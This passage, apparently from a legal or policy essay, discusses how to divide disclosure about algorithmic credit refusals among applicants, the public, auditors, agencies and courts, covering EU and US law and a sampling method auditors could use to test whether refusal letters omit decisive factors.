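
| Who | What they would get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The criteria applied to her and how they counted | She cannot tell whether they are true |
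| The public | Results and errors by group, and the sources of the data | The figures do not explain any single refusal |
| Independent auditors | The model, code and data, under a duty of confidentiality | The lender may be paying them |
| An expert agency | The same, with legal powers | It may lack staff who understand both lending and networks |
| A court | Whatever the dispute requires, if necessary in private | Somebody has to sue first |

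EU law already partly follows this division. In the 2025 ruling on CK's contract, the Court of Justice rejected complex formulas as explanations for the person, but required controllers to give protected material to an authority or court. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a supervisory authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to check compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Most of the requirements it would be checking do not apply to credit models until December 2027. Source code may also reveal little about a neural network, because the learned weights determine the result and the code mostly runs the calculation.

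The pending Bulgarian case about a phone company may clarify whether a customer can get a court to order the release of source code. American credit law requires less, since under the official interpretation of Regulation B lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to analyse a network's activations.

Dividing disclosure this way makes Ana depend on people whose interests may differ from hers. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge this, and suggest paying attention to who funds auditors and giving group representatives a duty of loyalty. An auditor could also certify that a model is accurate and treats groups similarly without reading the letters that the lender sends to Ana and other applicants.

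An auditor could close that gap without much difficulty by taking a random sample of refusal letters and changing the input variables that each letter leaves out, to see whether the decision changes. If one letter in ten omits a decisive factor, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one such letter. If only one in a hundred does, the auditor needs about 300 for a similar chance. The auditor would also have to test combinations of changes, because applicants like Carl have more than one sufficient reason against them. Looking inside the model would be necessary mainly when the lender makes a claim about its intermediate steps, or when one group keeps doing worse and no input variable accounts for it.
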